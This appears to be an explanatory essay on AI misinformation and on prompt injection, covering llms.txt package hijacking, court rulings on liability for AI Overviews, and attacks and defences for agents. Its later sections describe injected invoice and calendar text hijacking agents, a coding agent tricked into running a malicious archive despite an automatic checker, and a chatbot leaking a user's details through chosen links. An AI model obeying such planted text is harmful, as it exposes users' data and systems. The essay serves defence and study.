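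The data-void explanation fits Germain's experiment very well. Google had recorded practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo noted, so one page could dominate the subject. Notopoulos failed once there was competition. But a data void does not rule out manipulation, because an attacker can look for one or create one by inventing an event that nobody else has written about. The direct citations in both studies suggest retrieval, and neither study shows that the network has changed what models learn in training.

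If data voids are the main problem, blocking the Pravda sites will help only until someone else fills the same gaps. A chatbot would do better to say when it has found only one source, or no source it has reason to trust. Doing so would make it less helpful on obscure subjects, where users have the fewest alternatives.

### Files written for AI readers

Some web pages are now written for AI systems. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt to show these systems where to find the company's documentation and how to use its products. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 such files. In 120 of them, each on a different site, they found references to at least one unregistered code package or domain name, which anyone could claim.

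The researchers registered a handful of these names and put harmless packages there that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) predicted that attackers would exploit the weakness and compared it to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through one supplier's software.

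Germain wrote a false page, whereas the researchers left the companies' own files unchanged and changed what a name in them referred to. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that the original instruction can be completely benign and come from a legitimate source. The danger comes when somebody else claims the name. A digital signature on the file would not help, because the company did write the file and the signature would be valid.

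This is also more serious than a wrong answer, because the agent acts on the mistake and runs a stranger's code. Hertz complained that agents treat suppliers' documentation as "ground truth" and that their human supervisors don't question it either. The companies could fix much of this with little effort by checking that they control every name in their files. About 2 percent of the domains had the problem, but an attacker needs only one that many agents consult.

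### Who is responsible for a false answer?

A German court has ruled that Google is responsible for the content of its AI Overviews, though in a case where nobody had planted false information. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview described the company as known for dubious practices. It also described subscription traps and included advice on what to do. The system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

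On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against Google. The judges reasoned that a list of search results points to other people's statements, whereas the overview contained new ones, in its own wording and structure. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final.

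A planted page would make a harder case. The court's main reason was that none of the sources contained the claims about the publishers, and it said Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with those sources. Such a comparison would not have exposed Germain's story as false, because the chatbots repeated exactly what was on his page.

Four days later, however, a Berlin court declined to treat AI text about cheap imitations of branded perfumes as Google's own commercial communication. The text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, suggests they may be compatible, since the Berlin case concerned trademarks and the AI had added little to the search results.

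Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling as "the accountability we need". In the version on Schneier's blog, *AI and Liability* (2026), they argue that an AI Overview rewrites other people's words and exercises editorial discretion, as a newspaper article does. They would apply the same principle to a restaurant site that summarises reviews or a service that summarises laws. They cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline refused to honour it, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Liability would give companies a financial reason to make their answers accurate, and users cannot easily ensure that accuracy by checking for themselves.

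The best argument against this is that companies would protect themselves by answering less. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by another law firm, warns that providers may moderate too strictly if courts attribute every generated answer to them. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* predicts that developers would remove some of the most useful information first. It cites *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American case in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. So even if a chatbot is like a publisher, as Schneier and Sanders say, an American court may not hold its owner liable for bad advice.

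The Munich judges considered a compromise in which a provider's duty to check an answer begins when somebody complains. This would meet much of the objection, because Google would not have to verify the whole web in advance. It would help a publisher that is falsely called a fraud, since the publisher has every reason to complain. It would do much less for people who are falsely told that a supplement has no side effects, because they don't know the claim is false and the company that planted it won't report it.

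## Is prompt injection a semantic attack, and can agents be defended against it?

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. It fits the definition of a semantic attack because it works through the meaning of the text while the software runs as designed. But it succeeds only because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and security engineers usually treat that kind of fault as syntactic. During 2026 developers sharply reduced the success rate of these attacks, but they cannot rule them out, so an agent's safety still depends heavily on what its owner lets it do.

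### One sequence of tokens

An agent's software puts everything the model reads into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence starts with the developer's rules and the user's request, and it grows as the agent opens e-mails, web pages and files. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it learned to in training. No mechanism stops a sentence in an e-mail from changing what the agent does next. Security researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker hides instructions in content that the model fetches.

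The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models identify the parts of their input more by style than by the markers that label them. If a passage imitated the style of a model's private reasoning, the model could mistake it for its own reasoning and break its rules. Such attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time on average. When the researchers rewrote the passages in a different style, the rate fell to 10 percent, although a person would have thought the two versions said the same thing.

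### Three attacks on an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its mailbox and a payment tool, and asks it to pay suppliers' invoices. An attacker could send a PDF that takes over the computer by exploiting a bug in the program that opens it. This is a syntactic attack, and the program's maker can fix the bug.

The attacker could instead copy a regular supplier's invoice and change the bank account number. The agent reads the number correctly and pays the wrong person. This is a semantic attack like the one on Libicki's health server, and it works on human clerks too.

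Or the invoice could contain a sentence telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and obeys it. This is prompt injection, and there are good arguments for both labels.

Schneier's essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) supports classifying prompt injection as a syntactic attack. In the 1960s, AT&T's telephone network carried commands on the same line as voices, so anyone who whistled at 2,600 hertz could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones, but it could not stop this class of attack until the 1980s, when a new system moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier sees the same mixing of data and commands in two standard syntactic attacks: buffer overflows, where overlong data ends up running as code, and SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes a database command.

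Libicki recommended a form of separation in 1995, in his chapter on hackers, where he argued that computers should treat outside input as data to analyse and never as code to run directly. He also ridiculed the idea of broadcasting viruses into enemy computers. It would work only if those computers accepted code over the air, he wrote, "but who would design a system to do that?" An AI agent that reads strangers' e-mails and can act on instructions in them is close to such a system.

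Prompt injection is called semantic because nothing malfunctions. SQL injection typically depends on punctuation that makes the database end a piece of data too early, and programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. The mailbox sentence needs no special punctuation, and the attacker could reword or translate it. Schneier called a model's ability to change its behaviour in response to input "a feature, not a bug". CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, recalls a puzzle about whether an actor is engaged after he speaks a marriage promise that a fellow actor smuggled into his copy of the script.

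The role-confusion study is evidence against a purely semantic reading, because the success rate fell to a sixth while the meaning stayed the same. Both labels are still useful because they lead to different predictions about the invoice agent. If engineers could perfectly separate commands from data, the mailbox sentence would fail but the false account number would still work. Prompt injection is therefore a semantic attack that a syntactic repair could stop, unlike disinformation. Schneier's essays on prompt injection do not mention his scheme of 2000, so this classification is not his.

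Some researchers instead use "syntactic" and "semantic" to distinguish styles of prompt. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) calls an injection "syntactic" if it relies on blunt override commands or encoded text, and "semantic/social" if it relies on flattery, threats or pleas of distress. Both kinds are prompt injection in the sense discussed here.

### Fighter pilots and fast food

Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan extended the argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described for fighter pilots. An agent repeats this cycle when it reads a page, interprets it, chooses a step and carries it out. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their observations because physics limits what a radar echo can show. An agent on the web reads whatever people have written, so an attacker can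 supply its observations without needing to be faster than the agent.

Raghavan and Schneier call prompt injection "semantic mimicry". They compare it to autoimmune disorders, in which the immune system cannot tell the body's own tissue from an invader. Malicious instructions resemble legitimate ones so closely that a filter strict enough to catch them all would also reject real requests. The essay also says that models "process symbols, not meaning". Semantic attacks still work on them, because an agent can follow a malicious instruction, such as one to forward a mailbox, without understanding it as a human would.

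In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier compare a language model to a drive-through worker, who would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who asked for them along with a cheeseburger. The worker considers what she sees and hears, who is asking, and what is normal in her job, and she can stop and ask her manager if something seems wrong. They argue that a language model reduces these kinds of context to similarity between texts, and that it tends to give an answer when it should express doubt.

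People are not always so careful. The essay mentions a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. While 1,053 paid testers were approving a coding agent's actions, the testing company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, would have blocked 89 percent of those actions. The testers were probably clicking through a long series of harmless requests, which is not much like facing a suspicious customer, but many companies supervise their agents this way.

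Both essays conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart and secure one is slow because it checks everything. A fast and secure one must be limited, like a drive-through system that understands only food orders and passes everything else to a manager. Raghavan and Schneier assert this trilemma without proving it, and they do not say how much of one quality an agent must lose to gain another.

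### Is it unsolvable?

The drive-through essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but its next paragraph says that nobody knows whether a language model can be made immune to it. A few months earlier, Raghavan and Schneier had written only that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), Schneier wrote that prevention is "impossible in the general case". A commenter replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules, and that a different architecture might work.

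The more cautious version has better support. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* reports that the role-confusion researchers also doubt that training can ever fix it completely. These doubts are a strong reason not to rely on the model alone, but they do not prove that every future model will have the same weakness.

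An imperfect model can also be part of a safe system. The internet's engineers built a reliable system from cables and computers that sometimes fail, although Raghavan and Schneier write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations".

### From magic wands to semantic integrity

In 2000, Schneier dismissed integrity as one of the "magic wands", but in 2025 he and Raghavan called for "semantic integrity". He had not really changed his mind, because he used the word more broadly in 2025. In 2000, integrity meant showing that nobody had altered a message. Semantic integrity means "verifying not just data but interpretation, not just content but context".

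Ordinary integrity would not protect the invoice agent, because both malicious invoices arrive exactly as the attacker sent them. Semantic integrity would require checking that the bank account belongs to the supplier and recognizing that instructions about the mailbox don't belong in an invoice. Raghavan and Schneier ask how anyone could "checksum a thought" but leave the question open, and they give no general method for building such checks. Schneier gave a conference talk on "integrous AI" in autumn 2026, but he had not yet posted it when he mentioned it in *AI Security* (2026) on 9 November.

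### Promptware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection is only the first step of a longer attack. They call such attacks promptware and divide them into seven stages, modelled on those of conventional malware. Their main example is a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. To trigger the attack, the victim only had to ask Google's assistant about upcoming meetings.

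| Stage | What happens | In the calendar demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious text reaches the model | The assistant read the invitation's title |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | A technique called delayed tool invocation got the assistant to obey |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals its tools and data | Not shown |
| Persistence | The text stays where the model will read it again | The invitation stayed in the user's workspace |
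| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the internet | Not shown |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other programs, devices or people | The assistant opened Zoom |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | Zoom secretly streamed video of the user |

The essay's other main example, an e-mail worm that got assistants to copy its text into new messages, also lacked these two stages. An attack can evidently do harm without all seven. The list is more useful to defenders, who can look for a place to interrupt the attack after the malicious text has got in.

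Promptware can also turn into an ordinary software attack. Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Willison recounts how the researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make this agent install a package. That step was semantic, but the rest of the attack was syntactic. The package could tamper with files that Cline's release system also used, and steal the key for publishing new versions. Cline was slow to act on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the tool. Fortunately, the only change was that it also installed another AI agent.

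### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that check inputs and outputs. The results have improved quickly. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, according to figures that Schneier on Security quotes. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8; 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company; and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios.

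Filters and other safeguards can matter as much as training. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5 percent with them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model became worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in. Pasted text appears in the user's part of the input, and the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions, so training it to distrust web pages may not help.

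Low success rates are less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. If the 0.2 percent rate held in practice, an attacker who sent one malicious invoice to each of 10,000 companies would expect to hijack about 20 agents. Rates also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 percent of the time, even with safeguards. The same model ran an e-mail assistant that the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to attack, and after 6,000 attempts nobody had extracted its secret.

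Attackers have defeated many published filters by studying how each one works and adapting to it. Anthropic's auto mode may show how quickly this can happen. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its coding agent with auto mode on. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running code that silently loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

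Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never treated the attacker's text as an instruction. Anthropic's users could therefore still be at risk even if its test result was accurate.

### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against fixed rules before every action.

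If the invoice agent worked this way, the mailbox sentence would reach only the second model, which cannot send e-mail. The agent could still pay the false account, because the plan takes the account number from the invoice. To prevent that, the company would need a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence, which is a much smaller loss than the trilemma suggests. The design works least well for open-ended requests, such as asking an agent to do whatever an e-mail says, because nobody can write the plan before reading the e-mail. Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, which also uses fixed rules about where information may flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

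### Limiting what an agent can do

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that malicious text will get in and to restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Willison warns against giving an agent three things at once: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the invoice agent has all three. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. The setting makes stealing data much harder, but it does not prevent injections, which can still make an answer wrong.

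Fixed limits can have flaws too. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could visit, to stop malicious pages from getting it to put private information into an address. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that got it to spell out a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing Claude's ability to follow those links. A faulty rule like this is a conventional bug that a developer can fix, unlike a model's tendency to obey strangers.

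Some systems have such broad permissions that an attacker hardly needs a trick. Meta had allowed its support chatbot to link Instagram accounts to new e-mail addresses, and in 2026 hackers took over well-known accounts by asking it to do so.

The company with the invoice agent could block the agent from e-mailing outside addresses, so the mailbox would stay private even if the agent obeyed the malicious sentence. The false account number needs a separate check, because sending money to outsiders is the agent's job. The agent could pay only accounts already on file, and an employee could confirm any change by calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the employee would have few requests to check and a better chance of noticing a false one.
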